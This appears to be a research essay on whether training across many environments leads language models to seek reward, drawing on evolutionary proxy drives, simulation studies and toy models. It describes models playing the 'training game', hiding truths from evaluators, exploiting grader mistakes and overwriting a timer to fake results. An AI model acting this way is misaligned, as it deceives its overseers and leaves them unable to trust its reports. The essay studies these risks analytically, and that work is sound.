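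Sterelny denies that the same reasoning applies to wants. The parts of a single body have the same evolutionary interests, so selection doesn't favour deceptive signals between them and tends to make internal signals clear. Thirst, for example, is usually a reliable sign that the body needs water. When drives conflict, a fixed ranking can often determine which one the animal acts on. Preferences are useful only when drives are inadequate, such as when an animal has very many possible actions or has needs that are new to its species. Sterelny thinks that humans, and perhaps a few other species, have made the transition from drives to preferences, but that even in humans it is "very unlikely to be complete".

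Spurrett replies that there are limits to how clear the body's internal signals can become. Even if they were perfectly clear, an animal with rich beliefs about its surroundings could still gain from tracking how valuable different outcomes are. *The benefits of rule following* also concludes that Sterelny's account of when desires replace drives does not fully succeed.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that the line between drives and preferences is so clear. Even a drive as basic as the male sex drive has an aim in the outside world, which is to impregnate the female. Abstract goals may still need feelings to motivate anyone. Papineau cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who had lost the normal emotional reactions to real and imagined situations and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without deciding. This need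 for feelings would help explain why understanding heredity doesn't by itself make people want more descendants.

Papineau also points out that animals can learn new wants without having preferences in Sterelny's sense. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and will learn new behaviour to reach it even when no food follows. So learning can add narrow proxies to an animal's existing ones, as when the landmark becomes a proxy for food, which is already a proxy for fitness. A more varied life could give an animal more of these learned wants without making any of them more general.

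A goal can also be more general without being closer to fitness. Wanting status is more abstract than wanting fruit, and it can guide an animal through a wider range of situations. But an animal that gains status in ways that harm its young satisfies that preference while reducing its fitness.

### Which rewards serve fitness best?

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether agents leave more descendants, or the nearest simulated equivalent, when they pursue fitness. Their agents learn by reinforcement, but the reward comes from inside the agent, like the pleasure of eating. It therefore plays the part of a drive. The target is a separate fitness score that the researchers calculate from the agent's whole life. They searched for the reward function $r$ that gave the highest fitness on average across a set of environments:

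$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; E_{\text{environments}}\; E_{\text{lives}}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the history of one life and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The candidates included rewards that simply translated fitness into reward.

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in different corners, which allowed six arrangements. The boxes stayed in the same place throughout each life. A closed box always contained food. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate, and eating left it satiated for one step.

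The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. These were the best rewards in that condition:

| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward found | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
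| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. The agent therefore learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, which produced more food in most arrangements than staying with one. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside a single box and waited for it to close. Some other reward functions rewarded opening boxes too strongly, and those agents had lower fitness because they opened boxes even more often but didn't take enough time to eat.

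In another condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half. The best reward function again gave more reward for being hungry with a box open than for other hungry states. An agent with this reward function spent the first half playing with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it had already learned to reach and open them.

In the second experiment, a bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It also planned its moves as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it ignored where it had just searched and expected worms where it had found them before.

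This time the researchers looked for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty, meaning doing something the bird hadn't done recently. The novelty reward was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken 2 steps ago earned 0.5, and one last taken 20 steps ago earned 0.95. In lives of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms on average, birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds with the best combination ate 408.7. The best combination weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

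A bird that cared only about fitness did much worse than one that acted randomly, because it kept returning to places where it mistakenly expected food. A taste for novelty made birds search elsewhere. According to Singh and colleagues, a major function of rewards like this is to make up for an agent's limits. In the box experiment, the main limit was a short life. With enough time in an unchanging world, and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour, even a simple reward for eating would have led to the behaviour with the highest fitness. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that proxies compensate for poor beliefs.

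Unlike animals, the agents could tell at once when they had gained fitness, because fitness was simply food. The supply explanation doesn't apply either, since the search included fitness-based rewards. Even so, pursuing the target wasn't the best motive for agents like these.

The best reward was certain to do at least as well as the fitness-based one, because the search included both. The informative results are the size of the difference and what the best reward contained, though its contents depended partly on the researchers, who included features of the boxes and a measure of novelty because they expected them to be useful.

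More importantly, Singh and colleagues didn't compare less varied sets of environments with more varied ones, so their results show which rewards work well across a given set, but not the effect of making the set more diverse. The results do suggest that a reward survives if whatever it encourages is useful throughout the set. Food was always in boxes, so a liking for opening boxes was always useful. If some environments had contained only empty boxes, with the food elsewhere, that liking would have been less useful.

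The worm experiment is weak evidence that greater unpredictability favours a more general drive. The food in it moved after every meal, and the best reward included a liking for anything the bird hadn't done lately. In another experiment, where the food stayed in the same two places for life, the best reward included a liking for a particular kind of object. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two experiments used different agents and offered them different rewards. But if unpredictability does favour a more general drive, that drive is curiosity, which is further from fitness than hunger is.

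### Many drives or one?

A changing environment might also favour keeping several drives. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that each of an animal's goals is a different proxy for fitness, and that balancing them approximates fitness better than pursuing one to excess. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and other parts of the brain arbitrate between competing goals. In addiction, the system gets stuck on one goal at the expense of the rest.

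Their case rests on argument rather than experiment, and it mainly counts against having a single proxy. An animal that accurately pursued fitness itself would not have this problem, because it would stop eating or drinking when something else became more useful. Several drives could still be safer for an animal that judges fitness poorly, since a mistake about one drive need not ruin its pursuit of the others.

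Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population whose drives could change along with its surroundings. The simulated creatures learned by reinforcement. Each inherited from its mother weights that determined how rewarding various things were, and expectations of how much of each reward it would receive over time. When a creature became a parent, it passed on weights and expectations adjusted by its own experience. Bailey then changed the environment in ways that threatened the population's survival. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that was initially rewarding, did more of what was beneficial, and responded appropriately to new kinds of object.

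These creatures adapted by changing how much they wanted particular things. Nothing rewarded survival as such. Unlike genes, the weights changed with a parent's experience, so the process was faster than natural selection and closer to the way parents hand down habits. Bailey also considers giving a simulated animal a large reward for each surviving offspring, but objects that the feedback would be too rare. The animal would have to do many things right, perhaps several times over, before it received any reward, and would be unlikely to do so by chance.

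### What would make it worth pursuing offspring directly?

Robson and Robalino give a similar reason why individuals don't simply value offspring. People have so few children that counting them is a poor way to learn. In their example, option A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each option once, picks whichever produced more children and tosses a coin if there is a tie will choose A only 2/3 of the time. After the trial, this person can expect 1.56 children per choice, while someone born preferring A can expect 1.67.

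This assumes that A has been the better option for a long time. If A is instead better in half of all generations and B in the other half, an inborn preference for either yields an average of 1.5 children, while the experimenter still gets 1.56. This kind of change would favour paying attention to children over having a fixed preference.

But people can learn from things other than children. Suppose the better option also provides a meal on two thirds of days and the worse option on one third, and that someone tries each for ten days. If they then choose the option that provided more meals, they will be right about 94% of the time and have 1.65 children on average. Wanting food and learning how to get it therefore leads to more children than either the inborn preference or counting children.

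Choosing the option with more meals works better than counting children only while more food usually means more children. Once that option leads to fewer children in more than about 31% of generations, counting children becomes the better policy. Learning from other people's families would lower that threshold, as long as the families were similar enough to compare. A changing environment could therefore favour attending to descendants directly if it broke the link between food and children often enough.

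None of the simulations showed that variation of that kind produces the pursuit of fitness. Of the possible effects, learning new means to existing ends is the best supported, since theory predicts it under the right kind of change and animals such as sticklebacks do learn from the results of their actions. Bailey's simulation shows that drives themselves can also shift when the environment changes. The evidence for more general drives is weaker, and the curious birds ate the most worms although eating was only a small part of what they wanted.

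## Why might training across many environments produce a model that seeks reward?

The simulated birds that wanted only worms ate almost nothing, because they were poor judges of where the next worm would be. A language model may judge far better what will earn a high score, and its training can be much more varied than three corridors. Developers can train a single model to write software, prove theorems, answer medical questions and play games, with tests, answer keys and human raters as the graders. The argument that this leads to reward-seeking has four steps:

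1. A narrow heuristic, such as "write a long, confident answer", raises reward only in the few environments it happens to suit.
2. Working out what the grader will reward, and doing that, raises reward in nearly all of them.
3. Each update strengthens whatever in the model helped to produce a high score, so a disposition that helps in many environments gains strength more often.
4. With enough varied training, the general disposition therefore comes to control more of the model's behaviour than the narrow heuristics do.

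In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) mainly argues that working out what the grader rewards helps a model in nearly every environment. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that a model is more likely to learn a goal the more reliably that goal correlates with reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris describe how updates add up across environments.

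### Why understanding the grader pays

Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using a computer. The company then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics puzzles, strategy games, programming and business advice. People judge much of the work but rely on an automatic score for some tasks.

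Variety in training makes rote learning impractical. A model that only had to predict one newspaper's wedding announcements could memorize them sentence by sentence. To predict many kinds of text very accurately, a model has to learn principles that hold across all of them, such as how causes lead to effects. Cotra expects varied reinforcement learning to also favor skills that help in as many situations as possible.

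One of these skills is situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is a model in training and understanding the people who score it. Alex would have plenty of evidence about its situation, because evaluators would tell it that it is an AI system, and a company that wanted help with AI research would teach it how training works. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks.

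This knowledge lets the model get extra reward whenever evaluators make mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, and the model had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have scored better by hiding the fact. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators, and knowingly ignores what they intended whenever doing so gets it more reward.

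Developers might respond with still more varied training, so that the model doesn't settle on a bad habit that happened to be rewarded in a few situations. Cotra expects this to change how the model seeks reward, but not to stop it from doing so. More careful evaluators would catch more lies, but the model would learn which lies they still miss. Plain honesty could at best earn as much reward as reward-seeking, and only if the model could never tell during training that dishonesty would earn more.

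The argument is stronger against narrow heuristics than against other general motives. "Do what the instructions ask" also works in nearly every environment, and it doesn't require the model to work out how the grader behaves. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader departs from the instructions in a way the model can predict. In the break-even calculation, $q$ would then be the share of episodes where this happens. Adding new tasks with accurate graders would lower $q$ and so favour following instructions.

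Cotra leaves open whether Alex would want reward for its own sake, or might have a mixture of other motives and play the training game anyway. Both count as reward-seeking, since OpenAI explains that a reward-seeker may value the grader's approval in itself or pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### Goals that reliably go with reward

Ngo and colleagues' main heuristic for predicting what a model will come to want is that, all else equal, models are more likely to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward". Suppose a model trains on programming, essays and customer service. Passing tests is correlated with reward only in programming, and pleasing a reader only in essays and customer service, but getting a high score is correlated with reward in all three by definition.

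Some of the goals they consider concern the feedback itself, such as maximizing the number that a human supervisor records. A model might acquire such a goal by exploiting flaws in its scoring, because each success would reinforce the habit of thinking about the feedback. In principle this could happen even with a flawless reward function, since tampering with the feedback can produce a high score under any reward function.

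But the heuristic could also favor goals other than reward. According to Ngo and colleagues, a wider range of tasks would remove many of the accidental correlations between reward and other features of the environment, but some might remain. Many real tasks require resources, for example, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. If human graders everywhere tend to believe whatever sounds convincing, being convincing will also correlate with reward across many tasks, and varied training wouldn't remove that goal either.

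### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris describe how such a correlation could come to influence behaviour. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that affects its actions, often only in certain contexts. For example, a pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. The pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of the robot's actions more, or in more contexts. Training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence.

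In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions the system believes will lead to a particular result. A desire for reward is a motivation, but so is something as simple as a tendency to close every bracket in a program.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to predict which patterns training will select. In the graph for a simple coding model, the model's actions affect which tests it passes and the reward model's score, and both of these affect its reward. The reward then affects how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have once the model is in use. A reader can place a possible aim on the graph and work out whether pursuing it would increase that influence.

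An aim can do well on this test without being a cause of selection. Suppose a model aims for a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. If it edits the file without changing the reward used in training, the update won't strengthen the pattern that led to the edit. But if it can't reach the file, its best option may be to pass the task's tests, which raises both the number in the file and the reward used in training. Training will then strengthen this aim, just as it would strengthen the aim of getting reward.

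The graph therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking over every alternative. A kludge of narrow motivations could score just as well, and so could a model that scored well in training in order to gain power later. The argument against the kludge is that a model in an unfamiliar environment has no heuristics tailored to that environment, but may already know what would score well. If a general motive to score well has even a little influence, it will sometimes lead to higher-scoring actions than the old heuristics do, and training will strengthen it.

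In a made-up example, a model trained mostly on essays starts receiving programming tasks, and the training algorithm compares eight responses to the same task. In six of them, the model follows its habit of explaining at length, and each scores 0.2. In the other two, it considers what the tests probably check, handles those cases, and scores 0.8. The average is 0.35, so the two better responses are 0.45 above it and the other six are 0.15 below. The update makes the reasoning behind the better responses more likely, and some of that change may carry over to the next unfamiliar task.

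The advantage doesn't last, because after enough programming tasks the model may handle the usual cases out of habit. Once all eight responses score 0.8, none is above average, and the update no longer favours the ones that involved thinking about the tests. If this is how the general motive grows, it depends on a continuing supply of environments in which old habits fail, and long practice in familiar ones won't strengthen it much.

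Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to how language models learn from text. Each passage trains a model both to reproduce that passage and to use general patterns that help predict it. Because general patterns help with many passages, training strengthens them more overall. A commenter replies that language models also memorize some passages word for word, and larger models seem to memorize a larger share of their training documents.

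A more basic weakness of the comparison is that predicting text well is a skill, not a motive. Varied training could make a model better at working out what any task demands, whether the model uses that skill to earn reward or to help the user. Training would also strengthen a general motive to seek reward only if reasoning about reward produced better scores than reasoning about the task.

### What selection leaves out

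Mallen and Shlegeris think a model's motives depend on both selection and other factors, which they group as an "implicit prior". This prior includes whatever remains from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Simplicity may also matter, because a single broad motive might take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. Redwood Research describes reward-seeking and its close relatives as simple goals that generalize well across training. Narrow habits are faster, because a model can act on them without working out what the grader will reward. A reward-seeker could still use such habits most of the time and override them when they would reduce its reward.

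The order of events may also matter, because a model penalized for a trick a few times early in training may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without discovering some kinds of cheating that training would have strengthened. They expect even very capable models to fall short of the behaviour that earns the most reward, so the intended motives may survive.

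Cotra is less willing to rely on this. She thinks it is brittle to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a world-changing model, yet weak enough to favour good behaviour that predictably earns less reward than an obvious alternative. The disagreement is partly about how much less reward the good behaviour earns, and how often. Training could easily fail to remove a motive that slightly reduces reward in rare cases, but probably not one that greatly reduces it in common cases.

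### How training differs from evolution

If evolution left animals with proxy drives because they lacked pressure, information or supply, language models might be more likely to pursue the true target. Their training seems to provide more of all three, though the advantage looks smaller on closer inspection.

The proxy drives that evolution gave humans seem to have failed rarely or in a few recurring ways, whereas in training, what earns reward can change from one task to the next. For example, a human rater may like a long explanation that an automatic checker ignores. But tasks that look very different can share a grader, and a carefully designed grader should usually reward the behaviour its developers intended. Training may therefore push strongly against narrow habits but only weakly against doing the task as intended.

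The difference in information is larger, because a language model can often infer from context how it will be graded. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a programming task may include some of the tests. Models also have a good deal of information about their own situation. Ngo and colleagues found that even an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training.

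Training also scores each episode soon after it ends, which speeds up selection, but the model usually never sees the score and so can't use it to check its guesses about the grader. To outscore a model that simply does the task, a reward-seeker also has to predict the grader's mistakes, which are usually less obvious than the right answer.

Selection shaped human drives long before anyone had a concept of inclusive fitness. A language model, however, can learn what reward is before its own reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text includes discussions of reinforcement learning. If it sometimes reasons about what would score well, training can strengthen that reasoning from the first update.

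A model can know about reward without wanting it, but training may continue for thousands of updates after the model learns about reward, whereas people have understood heredity for only a few generations. However, pretraining also teaches the model about motives that could compete with reward-seeking, because the text describes people who are honest or take pride in good work. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the intended motives could have a head start if developers make them very prominent to the model.

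### Turner's objection

Turner disputes the idea that reward naturally becomes an aim. The main example in *Reward is not the optimization target* is someone who goes out for pizza with friends, thinking on the way that the shop is nearby and the evening will be fun. The taste of the pizza triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. The signal cannot strengthen thoughts about reward if the person had none along the way.

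Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the signal changes how the agent will think and act in future. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the room happens to be blue. Few people would expect the robot to start putting rubbish away to see blue walls. Turner sees no better reason to expect it to do so to get the button pressed. The robot is probably focused on the rubbish, so training strengthens its ways of dealing with rubbish.

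If the robot learns about the button later, Turner argues, it will probably already care about something that went along with reward. Suppose it wants rubbish put away and understands its own training. It can then foresee that if it presses the button, it will become more likely to press it again and less likely to clear up. This gives it a reason to leave the button alone, just as people can choose not to try cocaine even though it would be rewarding. Theorems that guarantee optimal behaviour don't change this, because they assume the agent explores far more thoroughly than a real one could.

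Perfect scores don't require seeking reward either. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward during training. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets the maximum reward without having any representation of reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the agent will keep pulling the left one.

Turner also considers an agent trained on varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Both tasks might strengthen the agent's thoughts about reward, while thoughts specialized to one task would be strengthened only by that task. This is essentially the argument for reward-seeking, and Turner grants that it could happen. But training still selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

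### Can a simple algorithm produce a planner?

One reply is to change the lever example so that the reward moves between the levers during training. Suppose also that the agent is a network with a memory, which receives a record of its past choices and rewards. Always pulling the left lever no longer works well. Training can now produce a network that fails a few times after each move and then switches levers, with no further change to its parameters. The training algorithm only strengthened whatever led to high scores, without any goals or plans, but the network it produced adjusts its own behaviour to get reward.

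So even if the outer algorithm doesn't pursue reward, it can train a planner that does. The example also supports the argument from diversity, since the network became responsive to reward only because the rewarded lever varied. But the network receives its rewards as input, which a language model usually doesn't. It may also do little planning. If the right lever always gives a reward, the rule "repeat a rewarded choice and change an unrewarded one" will do nearly as well as a more sophisticated strategy, so switching levers doesn't prove that the network represents reward as a goal.

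Another reply is that a language model can think about reward from the start, unlike the person who only thought about pizza. Turner's 2022 essay concerned a common class of training algorithms, and Turner acknowledged not having analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. In a 2025 follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdrew the argument that models would not know about reward early enough for it to become their main goal, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that primarily pursues its reward signal.

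Diversity also limits the claim that training selects as strongly for doing the rewarded activities as for seeking reward. The claim holds only if those activities earn reward throughout training. If a rater prefers sentimental sonnets to good ones, an agent that wants to write well and an agent that wants reward will write different sonnets, and the reward-seeking agent will score higher. How much this matters depends on how often such cases arise and whether the agent can recognize them.

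Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A model that studies its grader to write code that passes is seeking reward in the broader sense, but it might not have that preference. A commenter on the follow-up describes a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This case is borderline because the model tampered with the measurement but had also been told to make it small.

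The factual dispute is whether training across many environments produces one motive or many. A model that thinks about tests when programming and about a rater's taste when writing essays may have a single interest in scoring well, which grows with every success, or two unrelated habits that training strengthens separately. The argument for reward-seeking requires the motives in different environments to overlap a good deal, and neither the causal graph nor the novelty argument establishes that they do. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants. But *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that the misbehaviour of current models looks more like a set of reflexes than the pursuit of reward, because the same surface behaviour persists even when the model has evidence that the user dislikes it.

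## How many different environments would it take?

Suppose whenever an AI earns a high score by guessing what a set of tests checks, it also becomes slightly more likely to guess what a human rater likes. Every new environment would then strengthen the same disposition, and with enough environments it might become dominant even if it was very rare at first. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a mathematical toy model in which, under certain assumptions, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

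The number of environments can matter in the toy model because it affects how many chances training gets to strengthen a rare disposition. The model starts with an AI that almost never reasons about its grader and tracks how common that reasoning becomes during training. The break-even calculation doesn't rule out this effect, even though only the share of environments in which the proxy failed mattered there, because it compared two finished agents.

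### What the toy model contains

The toy model classifies every attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. In an attempt that isn't reward-seeking, the AI relies on local skill, which consists of habits that work in that environment but may not work elsewhere. Each environment has three numbers: the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts, and the average reward of the others. The two averages represent the AI's skill at each approach.

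The AI's expected reward is the average of the two skills, weighted by how often it uses each approach. If reward-seeking attempts score 0.6, other attempts score 0.2, and 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the expected reward is 0.204. Reward-seeking attempts score three times as high as the others, but they barely raise the expected reward because the AI rarely makes them.

Training changes all three numbers at once. Reward-seeking becomes more common where it scores higher than local skill and rarer where it scores lower. Each skill also improves, and it improves faster the more the AI uses it. The essay calls the underlying speed of each change its learnability. A change in one environment can also cause a smaller change of the same kind in others. The habit of thinking about graders, the skill of predicting them and local skill can each transfer to a different degree.

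### A race in one environment

With a single environment, reward-seeking and local skill can both eventually earn a perfect score, so reward-seeking has an advantage only until local skill catches up. Local skill gets nearly all the practice at first. If it catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, training no longer favours reward-seeking, which stays rare.

Reward-seeking can still win in two ways. It may score higher from the start, provided local skill doesn't improve too quickly. Or the two may score equally at first, but skill at reward-seeking improves so fast that it comes to score higher despite the lack of practice.

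The second possibility adds a factor that the behavioral selection model left out, which is how quickly AIs with different motives get better at earning reward. A commenter on the essay suggests that explicit reasoning about reward might help an AI find good strategies and reuse in other settings what it learns, but thinks it quite plausible that narrower drives do better. For instance, wanting to write fast code draws an AI's attention to slow loops more directly than wanting to score well does.

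### Critical diversity

The next case has many environments that start out alike and influence one another equally. The mathematics is then the same as for a single environment in which everything that transfers is learned faster. If reward-seeking transfers and local skill doesn't, each added environment speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but not of local skill. Reward-seeking usually wins once there are enough environments, and the critical diversity is the smallest number at which it does.

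The following figures are illustrative and don't come from the toy model. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts in each environment before its local habits catch up. Suppose also that reward-seeking will take over if training reinforces it a total of 50 times during those attempts, in any combination of environments.

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking attempts per environment | Environments needed |
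|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 500 |

A disposition that is ten times as rare gets a tenth as many chances in each environment, so it needs ten times as many environments. On a log-log plot, where every tenfold change covers the same distance, this relationship is a straight line. *Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight line in a case where reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well, while local skill hardly transfers. Similar arithmetic probably explains that result, although in the toy model each success also makes further reward-seeking attempts more likely.

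The essay then models differing environments as points in an abstract space, where transfer between two environments weakens as the distance between them grows. Starting probabilities, skills and learnabilities vary at random. In simulations of up to 10,000 environments, a rarer disposition again required greater diversity. The slope of this relationship was similar in three different spaces, including one with 100 dimensions.

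These simulations can't show how many environments a real training run would need, because the author adjusted the scale of the distances in each space until the critical diversity equaled a chosen value for one starting probability. Only the slopes are informative, but they describe the toy model, and nobody fitted them to a language model.

### When reward-seeking has no advantage

The result requires reward-seeking either to start with a higher average score across environments than local skill, or to improve much faster. If reward-seeking starts out rare and has neither advantage, it stays rare. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, analyses a single task in which two options earn the same reward and a third earns less. Each update strengthens an option in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, multiplied by how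 often the AI chooses it. The two better options earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose an AI does a task as asked in 49% of attempts, seeks reward in 1% and fails in the other 50%. Either approach earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average is 0.5. The update for doing the task as asked is 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, and the update for seeking reward is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the ratio of their probabilities from 49:1 to about 62:1.

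New environments can also remove an advantage that reward-seeking already had. Suppose reasoning about the grader gains 0.3 in a fifth of environments, where the grader makes predictable mistakes, but loses 0.1 in the rest because it distracts from the task. The average effect is −0.02, so adding environments in the same proportions would tend to make reward-seeking rarer.

The toy model arguably underestimates how easily reward-seeking arises, because it assumes that local skill can earn a perfect score. Geodesic also considers an AI that can complete only 80% of its tasks faithfully but can always succeed by cheating. If it starts with a strong tendency to be faithful, it first gets better at the tasks, but with enough training it switches to cheating. An AI whose grader makes exploitable mistakes might similarly come to seek reward after training in only a few environments. But it could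 instead learn to exploit each mistake out of habit, in which case local skill could still earn the top score.

### When transfer is no better than for local skill

The illustration assumed that a success in any environment counts fully in all the others. If only a tenth of its effect carries over, an AI that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 491 environments instead of 50. In the toy model, the amount that carries over depends on whether thinking about tests and thinking about a rater's taste are one motive or two. *Physics of RL* assumes an answer to that question without measuring it.

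Transfer of local skill matters just as much. Suppose ten environments are so similar that practice in one counts fully in all ten. Local habits then catch up after 1,000 attempts in each environment instead of 10,000. That makes 10,000 attempts in total, the same as with one environment, so the extra nine don't help reward-seeking.

### When the two approaches help each other

The toy model treats the skills as separate, so getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the AI when it reasons about the grader, and vice versa. The essay concedes that this is probably quite unrealistic. For example, however well an AI understands a set of hidden tests, it still has to be able to write code to pass them.

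The effect of relaxing this assumption depends on which approach helps the other. The essay suggests an improved version in which local skill also benefits reward-seeking but not the reverse, and says reward-seeking would probably take over more easily in it. Improving local habits would then no longer be enough to close the gap. But reward-seeking can also improve local habits. An AI that repeatedly works out that the tests include empty inputs may start handling empty inputs automatically, and then gain less from thinking about the tests. If everything the AI learns benefits both approaches equally and neither starts ahead, no gap opens, and the more common approach stays more common, as in Geodesic's example.

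### Costs, and the problem of arithmetic

A commenter on the essay objects that the toy model has no term for overhead. If reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, the commenter argues, learning both isn't worthwhile, and training should develop the local skill further instead. The essay does set aside one obvious kind of overhead, a penalty for long reasoning.

Even a small penalty could change the final result. Suppose thinking about the grader always reduces reward by 0.05. This hardly matters while reward-seeking leads by 0.3, but once local habits catch up, reward-seeking scores 0.05 less on every attempt and training begins to remove it. Reward-seeking could still survive if it had already become so common that the habits were rarely trained, or if the graders made mistakes that local habits couldn't be trained to exploit.

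But local skills take resources too, as the same commenter points out, because an AI with a thousand separate habits has to learn and store them all. One general skill that does the same work may need far fewer resources, and training might then converge on it however rare it was at first. So a term for resource use could favour either approach, depending on how much each needs as the number of environments grows.

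The commenter also considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalizes across environments, but rejected the definition because arithmetic probably generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. This objection seems harder to answer, because the toy model's dynamics don't depend on what the general disposition is about. The results would be the same if the AI checked its arithmetic in one kind of attempt and didn't in the other. The essay acknowledges that much of its argument would apply to any pattern of thought that helps in enough of training, including power-seeking.

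General abilities such as arithmetic also weaken the claim that reward-seeking transfers better. An AI can do arithmetic, read carefully and follow instructions out of habit without thinking about its grader, so these abilities fall under local skill in the toy model, even though they transfer well to new environments. If the AI mostly relies on them when it isn't seeking reward, adding environments gives reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

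### Thresholds in real networks

No experiment has measured how varied training environments must be to produce reward-seeking, but several groups have measured how many tasks it takes for a small neural network to stop memorizing and adopt a general method. They study in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this kind of learning, a network infers a rule from examples in its input without any change to its parameters.

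Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined each task by a hidden list of eight weights, $\mathbf{w}$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight input numbers $\mathbf{x}$ and an output

$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. It had to predict the output for each new input. The researchers trained networks on different numbers of tasks and then tested them on tasks they hadn't seen.

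A network can do well in training by storing the weights of every training task and averaging them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples. With the noise variance of 0.25 used in the experiment, a stored task whose squared errors add up to 1 gets about 55 times the influence of one whose squared errors add up to 3. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights directly from the examples:

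$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ hold the example inputs and outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't use any stored tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorized them. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples per task moved the network towards the memorizing method below that threshold and towards ridge regression above it. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights per task, although the range of possible tasks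 grew far faster.

### What sets the threshold?

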